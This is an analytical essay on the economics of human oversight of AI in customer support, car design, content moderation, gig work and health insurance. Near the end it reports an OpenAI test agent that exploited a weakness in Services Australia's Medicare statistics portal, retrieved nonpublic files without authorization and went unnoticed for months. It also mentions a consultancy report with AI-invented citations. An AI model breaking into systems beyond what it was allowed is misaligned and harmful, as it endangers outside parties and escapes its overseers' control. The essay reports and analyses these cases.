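Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, made a larger cut and has not announced a reversal. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said the agents and the remaining staff handled similar numbers of conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. The software passes a conversation to a person when it cannot resolve the problem, so people again handle the difficult conversations and do not check the rest. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other jobs.

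At $80,000 each, 4,000 support jobs cost $320 million a year, so Salesforce would have to lose a lot of business before restoring them made sense. It would be slow to notice the loss, because business customers sign contracts for a year or more and cannot easily move their data. Salesforce also sells the same AI agents to other companies, and admitting that they had failed in its own support department would hurt those sales. The lack of such an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the agents are working well.

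In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank was in fact offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologized and let the 45 keep their jobs. It called its original decision an "error" (*Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI*, Information Age, 2026).

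The bank's own figure could not have justified the cut. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would free all of them only if the average call took 51 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have replaced about nine people. The bank had misjudged how much work was left, which is a different mistake from trusting a bot's wrong answers, and the 45 employees went back to answering calls. Their union forced the bank to reconsider, and could do so quickly because its members saw the queues every day. Nothing suggests that customers had begun to close their accounts.

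### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford came closer to restoring human oversight. In June 2026 it said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees, after its automated quality systems fell short of its expectations. Charles Poon, its vice president for hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality car, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*.

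It is safer to say that Ford added human review than that it reversed layoffs caused by AI. Illingworth writes that Ford had let go of the engineers who used to do the checks, but Ford's executives said only that the company had relied increasingly on automation and paid too little attention to its most experienced people. The Associated Press describes the 350 as "hired or promoted", so some had never left.

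Ford calls the engineers internal auditors. They run compulsory weekly meetings to look for weak points in new designs before a part reaches the factory, and they train younger colleagues. They have also reprogrammed AI tools that were not working well. Ford kept its automation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections. When the software finds a problem, it alerts a worker, who can correct it before the part moves on. This is a form of flagged review on the assembly line, while the veterans work on design faults that the cameras cannot detect.

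Paying people to review designs is well worth it, because the factory repeats a design mistake in every car. In 2025 Ford expected a single recall of nearly 700,000 vehicles to cost $570 million, or a little over $800 a vehicle. If each of the 350 veterans costs Ford $200,000 a year (an invented figure), together they cost $70 million a year. Preventing one recall of that size every eight years would cover the expense.

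Ford rose from tenth in 2025 to first in 2026 among mass-market brands in the Initial Quality Study by the market researcher JD Power (2026), which counts problems per 100 new vehicles. Its owners reported 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than in 2025, the largest improvement of any mainstream brand.

The veteran engineers do not account for all of Ford's improvement. Ford (2026) says it also replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and began testing vehicle software in hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios. The biggest gain was in infotainment, and Ford attributes it to better software. The company does not estimate how much the veterans contributed, and some of the improvement may have come from more automation.

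The ranking also covers only the first three months of ownership, while warranty costs build up over years. Ford paid $5.83 billion for warranty repairs and recalls in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies* in its annual accounts. In the first half of 2026 it paid about $3 billion in warranty claims, roughly 8% more than a year before, based on the quarterly figures in Warranty Week's *Mid-Year U.S. Auto Warranty Expenses* (2026). News reports that Ford expected about $1 billion in warranty and materials costs in 2026 therefore cannot refer to the total. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, had said in January that warranty costs were going down, ArcaMax reported.

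Payments are a poor test of recent quality, since most of them go toward cars Ford designed before the veterans arrived. The money Ford sets aside for future claims should reflect improvements sooner. In the first half of 2026 it set aside about $2.9 billion, an eighth less than a year earlier, while General Motors' figure fell by less than 2%. This fits Galhotra's claim that newer cars are better, but the amount is Ford's own forecast and also depends on how many cars it sells. Recalls are also a mixed sign. Ford issued 153 in 2025 and 67 by early September 2026, a slower pace but still more than any other carmaker.

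Ford had a reason to act that Klarna lacks. Ford must pay for repairs under warranty, so it bears much of the cost of a bad design even if no customer switches to another brand. This keeps L high in the decision rule.

The company also needed experienced people to hire, and they may become harder to find. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 cancer care staff for a year as they used an AI system to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but specialists described their intuition as "rusting", and one admitted to approving plans too quickly. These accounts are the specialists' own impressions, not test results. If they are accurate, a company that tracks only speed and output will not notice that its future reviewers are losing skills it may later want to hire for.

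### Errors that customers had no reason to report

Zillow Offers bought houses at prices set by an algorithm and resold them a few months later. After the business lost money in 2021, Zillow closed it instead of restoring human oversight. Zillow wrote off roughly $30,000 a house on nearly 10,000 houses and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected.

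Zillow could not count on complaints to reveal its errors, because a homeowner who receives too high an offer accepts it. For the same reason, even an algorithm whose errors average zero is expensive. Suppose it overestimates the value of half of all houses by $15,000 and underestimates the other half by the same amount. If owners know what their houses are worth, they sell only when the offer is too high, so the company overpays by $15,000 on every house it buys.

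If Zillow had paid a local expert $500 to check each purchase, the checks would have covered their cost by preventing a $30,000 loss on one house in 60. But an expert who can spot a damp basement is not necessarily better than an algorithm at predicting the whole market six months ahead, and thousands of purchases depended on the same forecast. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Zillow, trying to catch up with a competitor, had deliberately bid well above what its algorithms and analysts thought houses were worth. Reviewers would have been little use to managers who wanted to buy more houses anyway. Zillow later arranged for Opendoor, a former rival, to make offers to Zillow's users, so Opendoor took on the risk of bad prices.

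A buyer can also miss errors when people have been in charge of the work throughout, as happened with a report by Deloitte's Australian firm. The Australian government paid the firm about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that its team had used a language model, and repaid the last installment of its fee, about A$98,000. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

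Deloitte had nobody to bring back, because its consultants had been responsible for the text all along. Looking up all of the report's roughly 140 references, at ten minutes each and A$200 an hour, would have cost under A$5,000, or about 5% of the refund. If Deloitte had expected a one-in-fifty chance that anyone would find the errors and demand money back, the refund alone would not have justified the check. The check was worthwhile because of the firm's reputation. Clients pay a large consultancy partly so that they do not have to check its work.

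### How often companies reverse AI-related cuts

Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how often companies reverse AI-related job cuts, but that it happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang" (*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*, Associated Press, October 2026). Most of the numbers come from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

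Robert Half, a recruitment firm, asked hiring managers in the United States and Canada whether they had hired again for roles they cut mainly because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) puts the sample at 2,000. Illingworth cites an Orgvue survey about regret; Orgvue sells workforce planning software. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, asked customer service leaders about job cuts.

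| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2026 | Hiring managers | Just under a third of those who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one |
| Orgvue, April 2025 | Business leaders | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had cut staff while adopting AI |

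Sources report the Robert Half survey result differently. TechSpot reports that 29% of surveyed companies rehired for the exact same roles, while Illingworth gives 32% of American managers. Information Age uses the broader wording "the same or similar" and counts only managers who had cut a role. A manager who cut ten jobs and refilled one would count as having rehired, so the share of jobs that came back could be far below a third. By the same figures, about two thirds of the managers had not rehired.

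The managers' reasons bear more directly on oversight. According to TechSpot, 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38% had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. If those shares refer to managers who rehired, about one in nine of those who cut a role for AI both hired again and cited quality control. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from publicizing the result. Orgvue likewise benefits if executives believe they planned their cuts badly, and executives who admit a wrong decision may not have rehired anyone.

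Two widely repeated claims about rehiring are predictions, not evidence of what companies have done. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring cheaper workers abroad. Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that cut customer service jobs would refill them under different job titles. Gartner's survey suggests that few companies had made such cuts, since only 20% of the 321 leaders surveyed, or about 64, reported them.

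Lists of famous reversals can understate or overstate how often companies change their minds. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that employers do not always publicize a reversal, perhaps because their shareholders liked the original cuts. Press reports therefore miss some reversals. But a company that removes its support staff and has no trouble afterward is even less likely to make the news. Suppose 100 companies cut staff and 20 reverse. If journalists hear about half of the reversals and a twentieth of the lasting cuts, they will report ten reversals and four lasting cuts. A reader would conclude that about 70% of companies reversed their cuts, when only 20% did.

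Some cases on these lists are also doubtful. Klarna appears as a reversal although its workforce has halved. Information Age includes IBM, which it says cut 8,000 workers in 2023 and then rehired some. That number resembles a forecast IBM's chief executive made in 2023, that AI might replace roughly 7,800 jobs over five years. IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States suggests that it still needs people, but its internal AI agent continues to answer 94% of employees' HR questions without human help.

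### What separates the cases

| Company | When errors show | Who notices them | Cost of one error to the company | Human role afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | During the conversation, if the customer knows the answer is wrong | The customer | About $30 a year in revenue if an average user leaves | Agents take over on request |
| Salesforce | During the conversation, if the customer knows the answer is wrong | The customer | At worst, one business contract | Fewer agents handle what the software passes on |
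| Commonwealth Bank | Within weeks | Its own staff | Overtime and longer queues | 45 employees still answer calls |
| Ford | Months or years after the sale | Drivers and dealers | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Veterans review designs and correct AI tools |
| Zillow | Months later, at resale | The company itself | About $30,000 a house, repeated across thousands | None, as the business closed |
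| Deloitte | When a reader checks the sources | An outside researcher | A$98,000 and some reputation | Consultants were responsible throughout |

Errors show sooner in customer support than in car design, yet Ford invested more in human review than Klarna did, so the speed of feedback alone does not determine whether companies bring people back. Fast feedback let Klarna and Salesforce rely on customers to spot bad answers and ask for a person, which is much cheaper than having someone read every conversation. Ford could not wait for complaints, because it may have built half a million cars with a fault by the time drivers report it.

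The damage a single error can do matters more. A wrong answer from a support bot usually affects one person and costs little. In 2024, for example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 over its chatbot's wrong answer. One wrong design or price forecast can affect thousands of sales. A company facing that risk gains most by paying for careful review of the few decisions that the rest depend on, as Ford did. Zillow had as much at stake, but it could not be confident that reviewers would forecast prices better than its software, so closing its home-buying business made more sense than hiring reviewers.

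Customers who leave without complaining are the hardest to account for. Klarna's user base grew by 32% in a year, which could easily hide the loss of people who left because of a bad conversation. The company could find out by randomly assigning customers to human agents or the automated system and comparing how many in each group are still active a year later. If 90% normally stay and human service raises this to 92%, about 3,200 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The human conversations would cost about $16,000.

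Even if a test shows that human service keeps more customers, a company might not bring people back. Suppose a hundred human conversations cost $500 and keep two customers who would otherwise have left. A payment app that earns $30 a year from each customer would gain $60 a year, while a private bank that earns $1,000 a year from each would gain $2,000. Competition for customers can therefore preserve human service at the bank and remove it from the app, even if both companies' software makes the same mistakes.

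## Platforms and insurers: when the person harmed cannot easily leave

A Klarna user who gets a bad answer can switch to another payment app, but someone Instagram bans by mistake has less choice, because their friends and customers are still on Instagram. Banned users usually pay nothing directly to Meta, Instagram's owner, so Meta loses no fees from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control their software because errors cost them money. This incentive is weak when the person harmed by an error isn't the one paying the company, and it disappears when the error saves the company money, as wrongly refusing an insurance claim can.

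### The side of a platform that pays

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. Meta has about 3.5 billion daily users, so it earns an average of roughly $57 a year from each. If it wrongly bans an average user for good, it loses at most that much a year, and less if the user opens a new account. If a check by a person costs $5, the price of a human conversation in the Klarna example, it uses up about a month of revenue from that user. An advertiser who spends $1 million a year brings in about $2,700 a day, so the same check pays for itself if it ends a mistaken suspension three minutes sooner.

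Internal documents described by Reuters in November 2025 suggest that Meta was careful with paying customers. It banned an advertiser for suspected fraud only when its software was at least 95% certain, and charged other likely scammers higher rates instead. Users who fell for the adverts bore the losses. Meta said the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

Advertisers have also obtained human review for themselves. After brands found their adverts running alongside hate videos in 2017, YouTube announced in January 2018 that people would check every video in Google Preferred, the package of popular channels sold to large advertisers. Those advertisers could see where their adverts ran and spend the money on television instead.

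Smaller advertisers have less influence. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech, but Facebook's revenue that quarter still rose 22% from a year earlier. Its 100 largest advertisers supplied only about 6% of its revenue in 2019. Most of the rest came from small businesses, many of which had no comparable way to reach their customers.

Sellers can be just as dependent on a platform. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, argues that large platforms serve their users well at first, then lower quality to raise profits once users and suppliers rely on them. In the research O'Reilly describes, the sponsored products Amazon's shoppers clicked most were 17% more expensive than the best results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures. Amazon replied that it clearly labels adverts and that the research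 misrepresents limited data. The research is about ranking, not human review, but a company that can show customers worse results without losing them can probably also give them a worse appeals process.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It could either let software remove more videos, including harmless ones, or leave more harmful videos online. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), YouTube chose to remove too much to protect its community. This also made financial sense, since YouTube usually loses only a few views when it wrongly removes a video, while a harmful video left online can drive advertisers away.

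YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed about 325,000 of these removals, and YouTube reversed almost half, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. Appeals had doubled since the previous quarter, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that restorations had quadrupled. The success rate of appeals must therefore have doubled, from about a quarter to almost half.

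Fewer than 3% of YouTube's video removals led to an appeal, so the number of mistakes is unknown. If only 5% of the other removals were wrong, YouTube left about 550,000 harmless videos offline, more than three times as many as it restored.

In September YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, explained that machines could not be as precise as humans (Tubefilter, 2020). No regulator had ordered the change, so the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor. YouTube depends on the people who make its videos, and some of them can take their audience elsewhere. But YouTube had not removed its reviewers to save money, and today's language models are much more capable than the software of 2020, so the company might now decide differently.

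### Account bans at Meta

For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned their accounts by mistake, often after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted BBC News, whose article *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases. In April, Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers. She got it back in August, after the BBC sent questions to Meta's press office. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access for 12 days to the support groups where he and other patients exchanged advice.

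Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It often reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, though it did not comment on the cases. This is probably because a news story about an innocent person would hurt Meta more than having to check the case. Press attention can therefore get a ban reversed, but only for people whose stories interest a journalist, and the reversal does not always last. Meta suspended Boussihmed's personal account again five minutes after she recovered her accounts.

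Human reviewers made mistakes too. A former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, appealed for a month before a human moderator reportedly confirmed his ban. Meta later apologized and restored the account, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's inquiry.

Meta has since reduced human review. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and that the company aims to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) indicates that the plan also covers adverts, so paying customers are not exempt.

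According to Meta, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If so, replacing the reviewers may be the better decision, as Lobel would argue. But cheaper review also lets Meta examine more posts. If it took action against 15% more of them, it would make about as many mistakes as before. Software that does better on average can also do worse for some groups. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some remaining teams have half their former staff.

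Appeals matter more when fewer people check the original decisions. Yet Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI, which may make the same mistakes as the first system.

Meta corrects some errors much faster. On October 17, 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, though its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity and the next day blamed an AI tool that its security systems had detected.

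In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts during the election. An electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, roughly 15 seconds of its revenue. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It then told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on either presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Meta can therefore provide rapid human review when it has a strong enough reason, which in this case was probably the risk of a wider conflict with the Brazilian authorities more than the fine.

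### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, but the figures don't show how much time a person spent on each, and software may have made many of the reversals.

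Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, mostly about Facebook and Instagram. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content.

| Dispute | Decisions after examining the content | Decided against the platform |
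|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are not error rates for all moderation. The low figure for suspended accounts suggests that many people who dispute a ban did break the rules. The high figure for content left up shows that platforms also miss violations, including in 70% of disputed hate speech cases.

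The centre made more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them it could not examine the dispute because the platform had not supplied the content, so the user won by default. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content. They also have little reason to look for it, because the centre's decisions are not binding and a platform that loses by default need not restore the account. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, fewer than 3% were independently examined.

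### Paying to reach a person

Many users told the BBC that they could reach a human at Meta only by paying for Meta Verified, and that even then the help was often disappointing. Meta did not comment. The subscription, which cost $14.99 a month in Meta's American phone apps when it launched in 2023, includes a verification badge, protection against impersonation and access to support staff.

Nonpaying users increasingly deal with software. Meta (2026) announced an AI assistant that provides free help with accounts at any hour, which may be an improvement for simple problems. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30% that year, partly thanks to AI. Recovering an account is a different kind of task from deciding whether a photograph of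 two adults in bikini tops breaks a rule on child exploitation.

Meta's monthly subscription fee of $14.99 suggests that the company could afford more human support if users paid for it. If support costs $40 an hour, the fee covers about 22 minutes. If one subscriber in ten needed half an hour of help each month, support would cost an average of $2 per subscriber, leaving $13 for Meta. The fee does not measure how much users value human support alone, because some subscribe for the badge.

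At about $180 a year, the subscription is expensive insurance against a wrongful ban. If one account in a thousand is wrongly banned each year, and support always fixes the mistake, the subscription is worth buying only for someone who would lose at least $180,000 from a ban. A company that sells mainly through Instagram might pay, but the cancer patient would have to put a money value on his support group. Paid support therefore directs human attention to the people with the most money at stake. It also gives Meta a small reason to tolerate wrongful bans, since they make the subscription more attractive, though there is no evidence that Meta bans people for that purpose.

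Amazon offers qualifying sellers human contact at no charge through its Account Health Assurance program. It promises to contact them before deactivating their accounts and to leave the accounts open while they work with Amazon on the problem. Sellers qualify by keeping a high account rating, which rises with the number of orders they fill. A new seller with few orders is less likely to have this protection, although a mistaken suspension could ruin the business.

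### Drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing companies can easily replace a driver while others are waiting to join. Suppose keeping a dishonest driver costs the company $2,000 in false charges, and losing an honest one costs it $300 in recruitment. The company saves money by dismissing anyone whose chance of being dishonest is above 13%. Among drivers right at that threshold, about seven in eight are honest. If the company also had to bear an honest driver's loss of $20,000 in income, it would have to be 91% sure a driver was dishonest before dismissal saved it money. These figures are invented, but a gap between the two thresholds arises whenever dismissal harms the worker much more than the company.

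Four drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its international business is based, after the company dismissed them for alleged fraud. Uber said specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that these employees had real influence over the decisions, and described their role as little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR and ordered Uber to explain them. In a related case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it calculated the fraud scores and earnings profiles that affected drivers' work.

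Uber maintained that people had made the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that it had not given two drivers the explanation they were due and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Thorough reviews of both cases would have cost far less, but the drivers needed years of litigation and the support of a union and a data rights group to get that order. The EU's Platform Work Directive now requires a person to make such decisions.

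A driver who uses two apps can keep earning through one after being wrongly dismissed from the other, but the dismissal can still be hard to reverse. Uber Eats suspended the British courier Pa Edrissa Manjang in 2021 after its face recognition software repeatedly failed to match his photographs. He asked for a person to check them, and in 2024 he settled a discrimination claim against Uber for an undisclosed payment. Uber said its process includes thorough human review and that automated face checks were not the reason he lost access.

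Companies publish little about how often such appeals succeed. For a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had lost access to an app. Companies later cleared nearly half of these 40 of wrongdoing. The sample is small and not random, but the result suggests that wrongful dismissals are not rare.

### Profitable denials in health insurance

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which cover people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can keep, within limits, the money it doesn't spend on care. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must ask for approval before treatment.

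UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients need care after leaving the hospital. It compares each patient with records of earlier patients. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used the program's predictions to end payment for nursing care too early, overriding patients' doctors. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care after UnitedHealth stopped paying.

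UnitedHealth says that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules and that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan a patient's care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The dispute is partly about nominal oversight, as with Cigna's rapid reviews. If staff had to stay close to the prediction, as former employees told the news site STAT, a doctor's signature would be weak evidence that the doctor made the decision.

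The lawsuit also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients won about nine in ten of their appeals. This measure is misleading because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the insurer may reverse a denial after receiving a missing document rather than because the first decision was unreasonable. The families estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other denials.

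*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organization KFF, has better data on denials, whether or not software was involved. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals.

To see what those rates mean for an insurer, suppose each denied treatment would have cost it $1,000 and each appeal costs it $200 to handle. We count partial reversals as full ones. For every 1,000 denials, the result compared with immediate approval is:

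| Outcome | Denials | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appeals | 885 | Saves $885,000 |
| Patient appeals and loses | 22 | Saves $17,600 |
| Patient appeals and wins | 93 | Loses $18,600 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **Saves $884,000** |

Some of this saving is legitimate, because some treatments are unnecessary. Suppose a fifth of the unappealed denials are wrong. The insurer then makes 270 wrong denials and has to reverse 93 of them. The other 177 save it $177,000, while it spends $18,600 on the appeals it loses. Each wrong denial therefore saves the insurer a net $587 on average, so L is negative in the decision rule.

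If a doctor checked all 1,000 denials for $50 each and caught 60% of the wrong ones, the insurer would be about $145,000 worse off. It would lose $95,000 even if the doctor worked for free. Catching wrong denials would save the insurer money only if patients appealed more than five in six of them. Under these assumptions, a penalty of about $1,700 for each reversed denial would have the same effect at today's appeal rate. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the penalty would have to be about $7,500.

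The sum leaves out several factors that make denying care less profitable. A patient who goes home too soon may return to the hospital at the insurer's expense. Insurers must also spend at least 85% of Medicare Advantage revenue on care and improving its quality. Members can change plans once a year, so an insurer with a bad reputation should lose members. But in most states, members who leave for the government's own plan after the first year can be refused the supplementary insurance that many people buy with it, particularly if they are ill. Ill members, who are the most likely to be denied care, are therefore among the least able to leave.

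A high denial rate also does not prove that an insurer is unusually harsh. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers, while Elevance denied 4.2%, according to ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026). But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, published in August 2026, uses newer figures from the largest insurers, which denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests. Patients won 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals, compared with 47% in privately managed Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports that the rate varies even within Medicare Advantage,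 from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to 93% at Centene. An insurer that denies requests with missing paperwork and approves them later will have a high reversal rate even if it makes few medical mistakes.

Public anger and pressure from the federal government have had some effect. In June 2025 major insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic requests immediately by 2027, while medical professionals would continue to review denials made on clinical grounds. Software can therefore approve care, but a person must review a clinical denial. This protects patients better than the reverse, but an insurer concerned only with its own finances would rather have people check approvals, because it pays for care approved by mistake.

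### A breach of an Australian government website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia was not using the agent and had no contract for its work. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, then found a weakness in Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and nonpublic files.

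Nobody stopped the agent, and OpenAI did not record the breach internally until August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Having people approve every run would have been impractical, since spending one minute on each of a billion runs would cost about $670 million at $40 an hour. Software would have to flag suspicious runs for people to examine, and in June that process either did not happen or did not work.

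OpenAI waited almost another month before it emailed a Services Australia address where the public can report security problems. Staff found the message a day and a half later. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

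Lost orders led Amazon to change its approval process, but similar market pressure could not have prevented this breach, because Services Australia could not take its business elsewhere and did not know that anything had happened. The error had cost OpenAI almost nothing until the company examined its own records.

That changed when Albanese made the breach public in September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notification of future breaches, a review of agents' tests back to November 2025, and more monitoring while new models are in training. He did not say how much of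 that monitoring people would do.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to respond, since it wants Australian customers and the government's goodwill. Its rival Anthropic also saw an opportunity. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government sites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". If governments prefer suppliers that detect and report breaches quickly, competition could reward better oversight even when the victim is an outsider. But a company that looks harder for breaches will have more to report than one that never looks and can truthfully say it has found none.

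## Whether customers and investors pay for human oversight

A company can earn back the cost of careful human review if customers pay more for reviewed decisions or investors value the company more highly because of the review. Most people say they want a human involved, but they are less consistent about paying for one. Those who do pay are often buying something other than a check on the software.

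### What people say they prefer

In a December 2023 Gartner survey of more than 5,700 customers, 64% said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. The question did not mention price, so the result does not measure whether customers would pay more to deal with a person.

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch attached prices to the choice between a human and an algorithm. They asked 3,971 people in the United States to imagine one of four decisions: who wins a coffee shop's gift card, whether a disputed traffic fine stands, whether a bank grants a loan, or who gets a place in a clinical trial. The survey randomly assigned each decision to a person or an algorithm, described both options, and let participants switch.

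When participants knew nothing about error rates, and price and speed were equal, 65% chose the human. That preference was easy to shift. Averaged over all the error rates in the survey, the results were:

| What the algorithm offered | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Same price and speed as the human | 38% |
| Same price, faster | 47% |
| Better price, same speed | 57% |
| Better price and faster | 66% |

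A driver who lost would pay $200 if the algorithm decided and $300 if a human did. Even so, almost 39% of participants chose the human when the algorithm offered better terms. Part of that was inertia, since 49% of people whom the survey had first assigned to a human stayed with the human, while 29% of those first assigned to the algorithm switched to one. The 29% are better evidence of demand because they had to act to get a person. A company that makes software the default and offers a human on request can therefore expect most customers to stay with the software.

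Participants also cared about accuracy. When one option made many errors and the other made few, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. But a better price doubled the share choosing an algorithm they knew was less accurate, from 17% to 34%.

These choices were hypothetical, and the participants did paid tasks online, so they may have been unusually comfortable with software. They also chose between a person and an algorithm, whereas human oversight combines the two. Some people may prefer the combination to either alone, since Sele and Chugunova found that more participants adopted an algorithm when they could adjust its answers.

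In Bambauer and Risch's survey, software rejected participants who failed an attention test, which cost them their 50-cent payment. More than twenty of them wrote to the researchers asking for a human to overrule the software. People may want a human reviewer most after a decision has gone against them, when it is too late for the company to charge for one.

### Experiments with real payments

Researchers can measure what people will pay for something by having them bid on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they completed a task. The researchers then drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much. Because the bid determines whether someone buys but not the price, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chance is worth to them.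 Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid $0.25. The same method could measure what people will pay for human review by comparing bids for a tool with a reviewer and a tool without one.

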